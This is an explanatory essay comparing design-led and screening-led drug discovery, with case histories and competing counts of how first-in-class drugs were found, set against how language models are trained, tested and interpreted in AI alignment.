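# Principled design versus empirical screening in drug discovery and in AI alignment

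## What are principled design and empirical screening?

Drug researchers can choose between two broad strategies, and AI safety researchers face a similar choice. Ezetimibe, a pill that lowers cholesterol, came from testing. *Novel amino-β-lactam derivatives as potent cholesterol absorption inhibitors* recounts that the drug's discoverers tried compounds on hamsters fed with cholesterol, without aiming at a particular molecule in the body. Regulators approved the drug in 2002, two years before a team at the Schering-Plough Research Institute identified the protein it blocks, which helps cholesterol enter the cells lining the gut.

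Nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, came from reasoning about the disease's genetic cause. The disease is inherited, and its severe infant form kills untreated children before the age of two. *History of development of the life-saving drug “Nusinersen” in spinal muscular atrophy* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the drug's development from 1995, when Suzie Lefebvre's group in France found the faulty gene, to December 2016, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug. Nusinersen is a synthetic strand of genetic material that works around the fault.

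Principled design means choosing or building a product by reasoning from an account of how it works. Researchers developed nusinersen this way. Empirical screening, which led to ezetimibe, means producing many candidates and keeping those that pass tests, whether or not anyone knows why they pass.

Nusinersen was based on a detailed account of what goes wrong in spinal muscular atrophy. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out some stretches and joins up the rest. Patients with the disease lack a working copy of the gene SMN1. They have an almost identical gene, SMN2, but a single changed letter in its seventh segment makes the cell leave that segment out most of the time, and the shortened protein is unstable and does not function. Researchers then found a short stretch of RNA next to the segment where a repressor protein attaches and makes the cell more likely to leave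 the segment out. Nusinersen is a strand of 18 chemical letters that pairs with this stretch and keeps the repressor off, so the cell keeps the segment and makes more full-length protein.

From all this, the researchers knew roughly where to aim, but they had to run tests to find out which strand to use. *RNA-Targeted Therapies and High-Throughput Screening Methods* (Zhu, Rooney and Michlewski, 2020) describes successive rounds with 9, 39, 20 and 38 candidate strands. It adds that exactly how the silencing stretch works was still in dispute more than three years after the drug's approval. Risdiplam, a later drug for the same disease, relied more on screening. Its chemical ancestor was found by screening more than 200,000 compounds in cells with an engineered gene that produced light only when the cell kept the missing segment. Researchers could not have chosen that signal without the earlier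 genetics. So the two labels are best read as describing whether most of the choices were based on reasoning about how the product would act or on test results.

Drug researchers use another pair of terms, which match these only roughly. In target-based discovery, they choose a molecule in the body and look for something that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, as Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, they look for a useful change in the disease itself, or in a marker of it, without first choosing a molecule. Target-based work can still involve a lot of screening. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug and the standard example of rational design, began with one compound picked from thousands in a screen against a different protein, according to *From fatal disease to functional cure*. Chemists then modified it and tested hundreds of new compounds to find one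 that fitted the protein driving the leukaemia.

### From a candidate to an approved drug

A drug target is the molecule, usually a protein, that researchers want a drug to act on. The mechanism of action is the whole chain of physical events by which the drug produces its effect. Researchers can know a drug's target without fully understanding its mechanism. For example, the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir acts on a viral protein called NS5A. Vincent and colleagues point out that knowing this did not explain how the drug could work with fewer than one drug molecule for every thousand copies of the protein.

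Developers first test a candidate drug in animals, however it was found. They try several doses in two species and look for the highest dose with no observed harm, which helps them choose doses for people. In the United States, they then send the animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans to the FDA, whose reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold. Human testing runs in phases, and FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for them.

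| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable doses and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early data on benefit, more on side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Benefit in a specific population, rarer and slower harms | About 25 to 30% |
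| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Continued safety monitoring | |

Multiplying the first three rates together leaves six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. All of the drugs that enter phase 1 had already looked good in the laboratory and in animals, so most promising ideas in medicine, whether they came from design or screening, turn out to be wrong or unusable once people take the drug.

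The FDA long expected two convincing trials before approving a drug, because a second trial makes a false positive much less likely. Under the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that it looks beneficial in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one sound trial would normally be enough if other evidence supports it. That evidence can include "mechanistic science", though a drug with a vague or nonspecific mechanism may still need more trials.

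An account of a drug's mechanism can thus replace some of the statistical evidence that the drug works, but it has no such formal role in showing that the drug is safe. Vincent and colleagues note that regulatory guidelines list the toxicology studies developers must run, and do not require developers to know the drug's target for a safety evaluation.

A first-in-class drug is the first approved drug to work through a given target or pathway, and follower drugs are later ones that work through the same target or pathway. Followers are easier to develop because their developers already know that acting on the target helps patients. A strategy that is good at producing followers may be poor at producing first-in-class drugs, and a count of all new drugs does not separate the two.

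### How developers make a language model

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines it slightly more narrowly, as a system trying to do what a human wants. Under either definition, the difficulty starts with how developers build these systems.

A language model is a neural network. It uses a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers begin with weights that encode nothing useful. They run enormous amounts of text through the network, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. After enough repetitions the network can write, translate and program. These abilities rest on internal structure that formed during training and that no engineer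 specified, whereas in older statistical models the statistician chose the structure.

A network that only predicts text is not yet a well-behaved assistant, so developers then use alignment training to shape its behaviour. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of several model answers they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this and most other current methods work by changing the data that the model learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, which produces its behaviour, but developers directly control only the data. They compare the process with industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions, but they note that a chemical engineer knows what will come out, while the exact properties of a new model are unknown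 until someone examines it.

Examining a model mostly means evaluating it, which is testing its behaviour under chosen conditions. An evaluation can be a standardized exam, a trial with expert users, or an automatic check that code the model wrote runs. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) classes these as behavioural methods, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Their great advantage is that they measure what people care about, but a model may behave well on the test inputs and badly on others.

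The question of generalization is how far behaviour carries over from some situations to others. Test scores alone cannot answer it, as a toy example shows. Suppose one rule returns the number *x* unchanged and another returns *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). They agree on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, so no test confined to those inputs can separate them, but on the input 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Neural networks have far more freedom than this, and many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data about equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute the differences that appear later, on unfamiliar inputs, to differences in the internal algorithms. More tests help, and adding the input 3 would have been enough here, but someone has to think of which inputs to add.

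Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Some researchers try to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Others look for broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and switch a pattern on to see whether the output changes as expected. The work is hard partly because a single unit often helps represent several unrelated concepts, and because checking every pattern under every condition becomes much harder as models grow.

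Interpretability deals with mechanisms, as principled design does, but it usually starts from a network that already exists. It is closer to the work that identified the protein ezetimibe acts on, after the drug was approved, than to the reasoning that produced nusinersen. Principled design of an AI system would mean choosing how to build or train it based on an understanding of the process that let developers predict what the resulting system would do.

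### Finding, certifying and repairing

Understanding can help researchers find a candidate, certify it (show that it is safe enough to use), and repair a product that has failed. Arguments about whether understanding is necessary often go wrong because they don't separate these tasks, and understanding may be essential for one but not for another.

Researchers found ezetimibe without knowing its mechanism, and *The Effect of Polyphenols on Hypercholesterolemia* records that a clinical study began while the mechanism was still unknown. Vincent and colleagues report that lenalidomide, a blood-cancer drug derived from thalidomide, won approval in 2005 and that researchers did not work out how it acts until 2014. Before that, the case for the drug rested entirely on evidence from animals and patients.

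Nusinersen's developers had a mechanism, but they still had to complete every stage of testing. *Spinal muscular atrophy in the disease-modifying therapy era* reports that the first human trials began in 2011 and that the application for approval followed a phase 3 trial in infants. The history of risdiplam suggests why this testing is needed even when the reasoning is good, since a correct account of how a drug helps can leave out what else the drug does. An earlier version, RG7800, had the intended effect on the SMN2 gene, and the account of the disease gave good reason to expect that effect to help. The developers halted it after long-term animal studies found damage to the retina.

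Counts of approved drugs by discovery strategy are evidence about how well each strategy finds drugs. Every drug in such a count, whether designed or screened, was also tested in people, so the count cannot show that a good theory makes testing unnecessary. It also cannot show that screening alone produces safe drugs, because the trials removed most of the unsafe candidates.

Knowing a drug's mechanism often helps most visibly when the drug needs repair. When some leukaemias became resistant to imatinib, researchers worked out how, and chemists designed successors to overcome the resistance, including dasatinib and ponatinib. *Past, present, and future of Bcr-Abl inhibitors* (Rossari, Minutolo and Orciuolo, 2018) reviews their development. Understanding the mechanism can also show that a repair is not worth attempting. In one cystic fibrosis project, a promising compound proved severely toxic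 in animals. The team gave animals a near-identical molecule that lacked the therapeutic effect, and at similar exposure the animals tolerated it well. The harm therefore probably came from the mechanism itself rather than from an incidental feature of the molecule's chemistry. Vincent and colleagues report that the developers used this result to justify ending the series. Chemists can sometimes repair a drug without a full explanation of what went wrong. *Recent Progress in Gene-Targeting Therapies for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes how they reworked RG7800 after the retinal damage, producing risdiplam, which the FDA approved in August 2020.

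AI developers have the same jobs, but in a different balance. They have succeeded at finding very capable models without being able to explain how those models work. Repair is less reliable. A developer can train a model further when it misbehaves, but Reis and La Cava cite several studies in which such training temporarily bypassed the fault without removing it. Certification is the most contested job. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance for generally intelligent systems in wide use, and that developers need a science of how data shape a model's structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour.

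Patients took ezetimibe and lenalidomide for years before anyone could explain how the drugs worked. Whether AI developers can also rely on testing without such an explanation depends on what made testing good enough for those drugs, and on whether the same conditions hold for AI. The central question in comparing the two fields is therefore when testing alone can make something safe, and when people need to understand the mechanism first.

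## How did drug discovery move from screening to design and partly back?

Until the mid-1980s, researchers usually found drugs by making variants of a substance with some known effect and testing them on animals or living tissue. Many companies then switched to target-based discovery, and after 2011 some took up phenotypic screening again. In most of the projects behind individual drugs, researchers reasoned their way through some steps and used trial and error for the rest, so the field did not simply move from trial and error to reason and partly back.

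### Screening with a theory behind it

Paul Ehrlich, a German medical researcher, noticed that certain dyes colour some microbes and tissues but not others. He concluded that a chemical might attach to a microbe just as selectively and kill it without harming the patient. *Drugs That Changed Society* calls this hypothesis "wrong but fruitful". Ehrlich also wanted a substance that was harmless to the patient even at a dose high enough to kill the parasites, because parasites exposed to small doses of a poison often developed a tolerance and passed it on to their offspring (Samuels, *Ehrlich's "606"*, 1911).

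Ehrlich started with atoxyl, an arsenic compound that other researchers had used to treat animals infected with the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Chemists had the structure of atoxyl wrong until Ehrlich and his chemist Alfred Bertheim corrected it. *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness* credits the correction with making new variants possible.

From there the work was trial and error. *A Review of the Reports on the Use Ehrlichs New Remedy* (Ballenger, 1910) lists three recent discoveries that made the search for a syphilis drug possible: the microbe that causes the disease, a way to infect apes and rabbits with it, and a blood test that usually showed whether a patient was cured. Ehrlich's team tested 605 preparations before the one that worked, which doctors therefore called 606 and which was later named arsphenamine and Salvarsan. According to *Origins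 of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, the team had once set this compound aside, and a later test in infected rabbits showed that it was effective. Ehrlich's theory gave him a reason to look for a selective poison, but he could not have used it to identify 606 as the right compound.

The German company Bayer followed Ehrlich's idea and tested more dyes against bacteria. Its chemists Josef Klarer and Fritz Mietzsch made several hundred compounds, and Gerhard Domagk tested them. One red dye, Prontosil, cured infected mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, which is hard to explain if the dye itself kills them. Domagk published his results in 1935, and a group at the Pasteur Institute in Paris took up the work, as *The Silent Pandemic* recounts. The group found that the body breaks Prontosil down and releases a smaller molecule, sulfanilamide, which stops the infection. Chemists first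 made sulfanilamide in 1908, as *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance* notes, so an effective drug had existed for more than two decades before anyone knew its use. The dye part of the molecule, which was the reason for making it, was not needed, but Bayer found the drug anyway because Domagk tested it in live animals.

Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist in New Jersey, relied on theory even less. He reasoned that microbes compete in the soil, so some probably make substances that harm their rivals. His laboratory grew soil bacteria on plates of jelly and covered them with a second layer containing the target bacterium. A clear ring around a colony meant that it was producing something that harmed the target. The researchers didn't need to know what the substance was or how it worked. According to Henry (2019) in *Etymologia*, Albert Schatz, a PhD student in the laboratory, had isolated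 streptomycin by 1943, and two researchers at the Mayo Clinic showed a year later that it worked against tuberculosis.

Drug companies copied the method with great success until it mostly turned up antibiotics they already had. *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* points out that the method could detect only bacteria that grow quickly on a plate and make large amounts of antibiotic. More screening of the same kind could not overcome that limit, so researchers had to work out where else to look.

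### Choosing the goal before the molecule

James Black, a British pharmacologist, joined ICI in 1958 already planning to find a treatment for angina, the chest pain people feel when narrowed arteries cannot bring the heart enough oxygen. Other companies were looking for drugs that widen the arteries. Black (1988), in *Drugs from Emasculated Hormones*, explains why he preferred to reduce the heart's need for oxygen by blocking adrenaline, which makes it beat faster and harder. In 1948, Raymond Ahlquist had proposed that adrenaline acts through two kinds of receptor, alpha and beta. The existing adrenaline blockers did not slow a racing heart, so Black inferred that he needed a drug that blocked the beta kind. Nobody had isolated either receptor, and pharmacologists inferred that they existed from how tissues responded to different doses.

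Black and the chemist John Stephenson began by varying isoprenaline, a synthetic relative of adrenaline that stimulates beta receptors, without success. Then researchers at the company Lilly, who wanted a longer-acting drug to open the airways, reported that one of their compounds, DCI, had the opposite effect. Black's team tested DCI on a beating guinea-pig heart, found that it stimulated the heart as strongly as isoprenaline, and dropped it. Their test did not separate the rate of the heartbeat from its force. When they built a new test that measured only force, in a small piece of heart muscle, DCI blocked adrenaline and had no stimulating effect.

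Stephenson immediately saw that he could replace DCI's two chlorine atoms with a ring of carbon atoms similar in shape and electrical properties. The resulting compound blocked adrenaline without stimulating any of the heart tissue tested. A larger team of chemists then searched for a safer and more active version and found propranolol.

Cimetidine, Black's ulcer drug, had a similar history. Histamine makes the stomach release acid, but the antihistamines of the time did not block this effect. Black inferred in 1964, by analogy with adrenaline, that histamine had a second receptor. His colleagues at Smith, Kline & French spent several years altering the ring in the histamine molecule without finding a blocker. Black began to wonder whether they should have been altering the side chain, and a colleague went back through the old compounds. One of the earliest had looked like a stimulant in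 its first test, but in a redesigned test it reduced acid by about 5%. The chemists built on this weak effect, partly by reasoning about how each change would affect the ring's chemistry. One resulting drug was toxic, so they replaced the chemical group responsible to make cimetidine.

Black chose both goals by sound reasoning, but in both projects the team had the crucial compound and misjudged it because of how they tested it. Black admits that he could easily have missed such compounds altogether.

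Captopril, a blood-pressure drug, came closer to being designed from start to finish. Angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) cuts two amino acids, the units that make up proteins, off the end of an inactive molecule, which turns the molecule into a hormone that raises blood pressure. At the Squibb Institute, David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti isolated a substance from the venom of a Brazilian viper that blocked ACE. The substance lowered patients' blood pressure when injected, but it was too large to work as a pill. Squibb then tested thousands of chemicals it had made for other purposes. None blocked ACE, and the company ended the project, according to the Lasker Foundation, which gave the two scientists its clinical research award in 1999.

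In March 1974, Cushman and Ondetti discussed a paper about a new compound that blocked carboxypeptidase A, a digestive enzyme. Researchers knew this enzyme's structure from X-ray studies, but nobody knew the structure of angiotensin converting enzyme (ACE). *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* (Cushman and Ondetti, 1999) describes how they used the first enzyme to model the second. Both enzymes contain zinc and cut amino acids off the same end of a molecule, but carboxypeptidase A removes one and ACE removes two. Cushman and Ondetti therefore drew a "paper-and-pencil" model of ACE's active site, the pocket where the cutting happens. They placed the zinc one amino acid further from the spot that holds the end of the molecule than it is in carboxypeptidase A.

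The researchers used the model to work out what a small blocker should look like. Their first compound was weak but acted specifically on ACE. The venom studies had shown which amino acids fitted the pocket best, so they adjusted the compound to resemble those. They then checked each contact proposed in the model by making versions without the relevant chemical group. They found room for improvement only in the group that bound the zinc. Replacing it with a sulphur-containing group made the compound 1,000 times more potent. This was captopril, which the FDA approved in 1981. The work took a year and a half and about 60 compounds.

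The same company that found nothing against ACE in thousands of off-the-shelf chemicals later found a drug among about 60 that it designed. Such a direct comparison is rare, but it is not quite fair, because the designers could also draw on years of experiments with venom. Histories of famous drugs leave out failed projects, and Cushman and Ondetti warned against reading too much into their success. They said that many equally rational projects had failed, sometimes because the rationale was wrong and sometimes because people gave up too early.

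### What changed between the mid-1980s and 2001

Most companies could not work this way before the mid-1980s, because they rarely had a pure sample of the protein they wanted to target. Gene cloning then let researchers put a human gene into bacteria or insect cells, which would make the protein in quantity. High-throughput screening followed in the early 1990s, using automated equipment to test a company's whole chemical collection, eventually one or two million compounds, against one protein. X-ray structures also became easier to get, so chemists could more often see the pocket they were trying to fill.

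The draft human genome of 2001 then gave researchers a nearly complete list of possible targets. Kinases, enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, are one example. Lydon (2009), in *Attacking cancer at its foundation*, recalls that biologists knew of only a few kinases when his drug programme began in the mid-1980s. By 1987 they had classified about 65 and expected to find as many as 1,000. The genome revealed about 500. The longer list gave drug designers more targets, but it also showed them how many similar proteins a new drug would have to avoid affecting.

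By the late 1990s companies were running target-based discovery as a production line. One group chose the target, another screened for compounds that acted on it, and chemists improved the best ones. Managers expected that speeding up each stage would produce more drugs, but the cost of each new drug kept rising.

### Imatinib

Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Scientists at Novartis, which sells the drug, present it as a product of design in their history, *Glivec (STI571, imatinib), a rationally developed, targeted anticancer drug* (Capdeville, Buchdunger and colleagues, 2002), and describe how the essential tools were in place before the search began. The title's word "rationally" certainly fits the choice of target, which rested on decades of research, much of it set out in *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*.

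| Year | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Peter Nowell and David Hungerford saw an abnormally short chromosome 22, the "Philadelphia chromosome", in patients' cells |
| 1973 | Janet Rowley showed that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces |
| 1982 | The swap joined two genes, BCR and ABL |
| 1985 | The joined gene produced an abnormal protein, BCR-ABL, and its kinase activity looked like the driver of the disease |
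| 1990 | BCR-ABL caused the leukaemia in mice |

Nicholas Lydon and Alex Matter started their kinase programme at Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, before the mouse experiments were done. Many scientists expected them to fail. All kinases have a similar pocket for ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. According to *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research*, the common view was that a drug aimed at this pocket would hit many kinases and be widely toxic.

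Finding the molecule was much less orderly than finding the target. For years the team's screens mostly turned up compounds that acted on a different kinase. The compound that led to imatinib came from colleagues looking for anti-inflammatory drugs that would block a third kinase, protein kinase C. While improving it for that purpose, the chemists added a group that happened to give it modest activity against ABL. Adding a single methyl group then removed its effect on protein kinase C and strengthened its effect on ABL. One more addition made it soluble enough to work as a pill.

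The team tried and failed to explain the drug's selectivity with computer models. Lydon writes that their idea of how it bound was "completely wrong". They thought it attached to the active form of the enzyme, but another laboratory's X-ray structure later showed that it attaches to the inactive form, whose shape varies much more from one kinase to another. The drug did have the selectivity that the sceptics had thought impossible, but the designers had found it by measuring compounds.

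Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon, tested imatinib on cells from patients. It cut the number of leukaemic colonies by 92 to 98% and barely affected normal ones. The company had planned to give imatinib by infusion, but the drug came out of solution during animal studies, so the team switched to a pill. Dogs on long-term doses developed liver and kidney problems, and the company had to run further studies in rats and monkeys to see if there was a safe starting dose. Human trials began in June 1998. At daily doses of 300 mg or more, blood counts returned to normal in 98% of patients in the early phase of the disease. The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001, less than three years after the first trial began and 41 years after the discovery of the Philadelphia chromosome.

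### Ezetimibe and the return of phenotypic screening

Researchers discovered the cholesterol drug ezetimibe through tests in hamsters, but the project began with a target, as imatinib's did. *Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol-Lowering Drugs* explains that chemists first tried to design a drug to block ACAT, an enzyme that processes cholesterol. When a compound lowered cholesterol in animals for some other reason, they used the animal results to guide their work. Researchers identified ezetimibe's actual target only after the drug was on the market. *Ezetimibe and Cancer* reports that an early compound blocked 70% of cholesterol absorption, while ezetimibe, a substance that the body made from it, blocked more than 95%.

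The best-known "designed" cancer drug owes its starting compound to a screen for something else, and a "screened" cholesterol drug began as an attempt at design. The words "rational" and "empirical" therefore describe single steps better than whole projects, though they still give a rough measure of how far reasoning narrowed a project's search. Cushman and Ondetti made about 60 compounds to fit a model of one enzyme, while Waksman's laboratory tested whatever soil bacteria would grow on its plates. The kind of reasoning also matters, because researchers in these cases, with captopril as the main exception, were usually right about what to change in the body but often wrong about how a particular molecule would do it.

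Interest in phenotypic screening revived after a 2011 count suggested it had produced more than its share of first-in-class drugs. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* contrasts the old version, which tried a few compounds in animals, with the new one, which can test millions in cells. It also estimates that 7 to 18% of FDA-approved drugs have no defined molecular target. Modern phenotypic screening depends heavily on tools from the target-based era. For example, researchers found the starting point for the hepatitis C drug ledipasvir by testing compounds on human liver cells engineered to copy the virus's genetic material. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* finds that in many successful screens, researchers relied on earlier knowledge of the disease to decide what to measure.

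David Swinney, a retired drug researcher, now speaks of a "spectrum" of strategies. In a 2025 lecture for HSTalks, he said that researchers find first-in-class drugs without a blueprint for making them effective and safe, because nobody fully understands in advance which mechanisms a drug will need. Screening in cells doesn't remove that difficulty. A large screen can return thousands of active compounds, many of them simply poisonous to cells, and the most potent are not necessarily the best to develop.

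## Which strategy has produced more new drugs?

In the best-known count of first-in-class drugs, phenotypic screening produced more than target-based discovery. In a count published three years later, target-based discovery led by almost ten to one. Both teams used lists of FDA approvals from overlapping years. They reached opposite answers mainly because they included different kinds of drug and defined "phenotypic screening" differently. Neither count shows which strategy is more likely to produce a new drug, because that also depends on how many projects of each kind failed.

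### The 2011 count

*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. It separated small molecules, the fairly simple chemicals found in most pills, from biologics, which are mostly antibodies and other proteins. It then sorted the small molecules by how researchers had found them.

| | Target-based | Phenotypic | Other small molecules | Biologics | Total |
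|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-class | 17 | 28 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Followers | 83 | 30 | 20 | 31 | 164 |

The remaining 20 approvals fit neither row. People who cite this work nearly always cite the 28 and the 17. Across both rows, target-based discovery produced more new drugs, with 100 small molecules against 58 from phenotypic screening. This count revived interest in phenotypic screening even though that approach was ahead only among first-in-class drugs.

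Swinney and Anthony suggested this was because companies often chose compounds by how tightly they bound to the target, while approved drugs act on their targets in many different ways that tight binding alone does not explain. *Recent advances in phenotypic drug discovery* (Swinney and Lee, 2020) details the example of aspirin, which permanently disables an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. Platelets, the blood cells that start clots, have no nucleus and cannot make more of the enzyme, so the effect lasts for the platelet's life of 8 to 10 days. A chemist who knew only that aspirin acts on cyclooxygenase could not have predicted this. The explanation is plausible, but the count doesn't test it. A test would need to compare failed projects to see whether ignoring such details caused the failures.

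### Why the 2014 count came out the other way

In 2014 Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis published a count of the 113 first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2013. They credited 78 to target-based discovery and only 8 to phenotypic screening. Part of the difference comes from biologics, which they counted as target-based. They reasoned that a company making an antibody against a chosen protein is following a hypothesis about a target, just as a chemist does. Applying that rule to the 2011 data is enough to reverse the result, because it raises the target-based count from 17 to 42, compared with 28 for phenotypic screening.

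Even among small molecules, Eder's team found more target-based drugs (45) than drugs discovered without a target (32). The team split those 32 into two groups and used the term "phenotypic screening" only for the smaller one.

| What the count includes | Target-based | Found without a target |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008, small molecules | 17 | 28 |
| 1999–2008, with biologics added as target-based | 42 | 28 |
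| 1999–2013, small molecules | 45 | 32 |
| 1999–2013, small molecules and biologics | 78 | 33 |
| 1999–2013, as above, phenotypic screening in the narrow sense | 78 | 8 |

The first two rows use the 2011 data and the others use Eder's. The teams disagreed about whether some drugs were first-in-class, and Eder's team counted 67 for 1999 to 2008, against 75 in the earlier count. The change among small molecules therefore reflects some reclassification as well as five more years of approvals.

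Those five years matter because drug discovery is slow. Eder's team found a median of 22 years from the first publication of the key idea, target or family of compounds to approval. Most companies could not start target-based projects until the mid-1980s, so many of the resulting drugs would have been approved after 2000. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, all but four came from projects begun before 1985, and one of those four, ezetimibe, started out as a target-based project.

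Eder's team also found that target-based drugs took a median of 20 years, compared with 25 for the others. This is weaker evidence of speed than it looks. A project that started in 1990 could appear in the data only if it finished within 23 years, so the slowest target-based projects are missing. The starting date is also partly a choice. For imatinib, the team counted from 1985, when researchers identified the abnormal protein, which gives 16 years to approval. Counting from the discovery of the Philadelphia chromosome in 1960 would give 41.

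### Starting from a known compound

Eder's team used "phenotypic screening" to mean testing a large number of mostly random compounds for a useful change in a living system, without a target in mind. They called the other 25 drugs "chemocentric", because researchers had started from a compound or family of compounds with a known effect. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, came from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Nitisinone, which treats a rare inherited disease, came from a family of weedkillers. Ehrlich's 606 would also be chemocentric by this definition, since he began with atoxyl.

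Swinney and Lee object that phenotypic discovery can be much more than random screening. They treat it as a way to fill gaps in what researchers know about a mechanism with experiments. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* defines a phenotypic test even more broadly, to include animals, cells and biochemical pathways.

Which definition is better depends on what it is used for. The narrow one is more useful to a research director deciding whether to buy equipment for testing a million random compounds on cells, since successes with old plant remedies are little guide to whether that equipment will find drugs. The broad one is more useful for asking whether people can find drugs without understanding them, because a chemist who modifies an old compound and keeps the versions that work in animals is still relying on test results.

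There is also an imbalance in how Eder's team applied the new category. They removed drugs that began with known compounds from the phenotypic total, but left similar drugs in the target-based total. Of the 45 target-based small molecules, 18 also started from known compounds, such as chemicals that already acted on the target or a related one. Sorting all 77 small molecules by where the starting compound came from gives this result:

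| Source of the starting compound | Small molecules |
|---|---|
| A compound with a known effect | 43 |
| A screen against a chosen target | 21 |
| A phenotypic screen in the narrow sense | 7 |
| Rational design | 6 |

More than half of these drugs started from a molecule chemists already had. Only six started from a molecule chemists designed, usually by imitating the substance the target normally acts on. "Target-based" is therefore a poor proxy for principled design. It usually means researchers chose the protein by reasoning, then found a starting molecule by screening or by borrowing an existing one, as the imatinib team did.

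The eight drugs from narrow phenotypic screening also address a limited range of problems. Three treat infections, four kill cells or stop them multiplying, and one suppresses the immune system. Researchers can test fairly directly in a dish of cells whether a compound kills a microbe or a dividing cell. It is much less obvious what to measure for depression or chronic pain, so success against microbes and dividing cells is not good evidence about how well screening would work for those conditions.

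Even the narrow count goes out of date quickly. Eder's team found no first-in-class drug that came from a reporter-gene screen, such as one that uses light-producing cells. They thought such screens had produced little despite 20 years of use, but six years later the FDA approved risdiplam, which came from one.

### Counts of all drugs

Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, went back much further and reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents covering 150 years. Sadri concluded that target-based tests had led to only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs. *Types is Types* (2023), a blog post about the study, puts the figure at 10.8% (123 out of 1,144).

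This result and the Novartis count seem to contradict each other, but they are percentages of different things. Technology Networks' *Rethinking Target-Based Drug Discovery* quotes them close together, as about 9% and 69%. The 69% is a share of first-in-class drugs, including biologics, over 15 recent years, while the 9% is a share of all small molecules, including those approved long before anyone could make a pure human protein to test them on. A low share across the whole history of medicine would be unsurprising even if target-based discovery worked very well.

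Sadri can answer that objection with yearly figures, which don't depend on old drugs. According to *Types is Types*, the target-based share of new approvals has grown but did not overtake the phenotypic share in any single year. Sadri and Eder's team do disagree here, because they classify drugs differently. Eder's team counted a drug as target-based if a hypothesis about a target guided the project, while Sadri counted only drugs found purely through target-based tests.

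Under the stricter rule, any important result from cells or animals makes a drug phenotypic. This is a serious drawback because almost every project that starts with a target later uses cells or animals to choose among compounds, so very few drugs can count as target-based. Swinney and Lee give imatinib, the cancer drug olaparib and the HIV drug maraviroc as examples of target-based projects that needed such tests to find a molecule that worked in the right way. Sadri argues that even the 9.4% work partly through unintended effects on other molecules, which researchers unknowingly selected for when they tested the drugs in living systems. This is a reason to test in living systems, but it does not show that choosing a target first was a waste of effort.

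Duval (2018), in *The inadequacy of the reductionist approach in discovering new therapeutic agents*, used an even stricter rule. Duval took the FDA's list of approved products as of 2010, removed biologics and drugs for cancer and infections, and looked up the origins of the remaining 394 small molecules. None began with a screen of a chemical library against an isolated protein.

The word "isolated" can change how a drug is classified. Ambrisentan, for example, treats high blood pressure in the lungs. Chemists at BASF found its starting compounds by testing the company's collection for chemicals that could push a hormone off its human receptor. Duval classes this as a mixed approach because the receptor was on the surface of hamster cells rather than isolated, though most people would call it a target-based screen.

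Duval's criticism also applies only to screening compounds against single proteins. Duval thinks the successful projects began with a thorough understanding of the disease, and one example is carglumic acid. Some newborns lack the enzyme that makes a substance the body needs to clear ammonia, and the ammonia can damage their brains or kill them. Carglumic acid resembles the missing substance and works in its place. Researchers arrived at the treatment by understanding both the genetic fault and the chemistry it disrupts, which makes it a clear case of principled design. The poor record of screening against isolated proteins is therefore not evidence against this kind of reasoning.

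### Cancer drugs that did not need their targets

All these counts classify drugs by how researchers looked for them. But a target-based project can produce a drug that works through a different mechanism than intended, and then the theory behind the project deserves less credit. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility for ten cancer drugs in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*.

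*What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* lists the six proteins that other researchers had developed the ten drugs to act on. Cancer cells supposedly needed five of these proteins to survive, so drugs aimed at those five were meant to block them. The sixth, caspase-3, helps a cell destroy itself, so a drug aimed at it was meant to switch it on.

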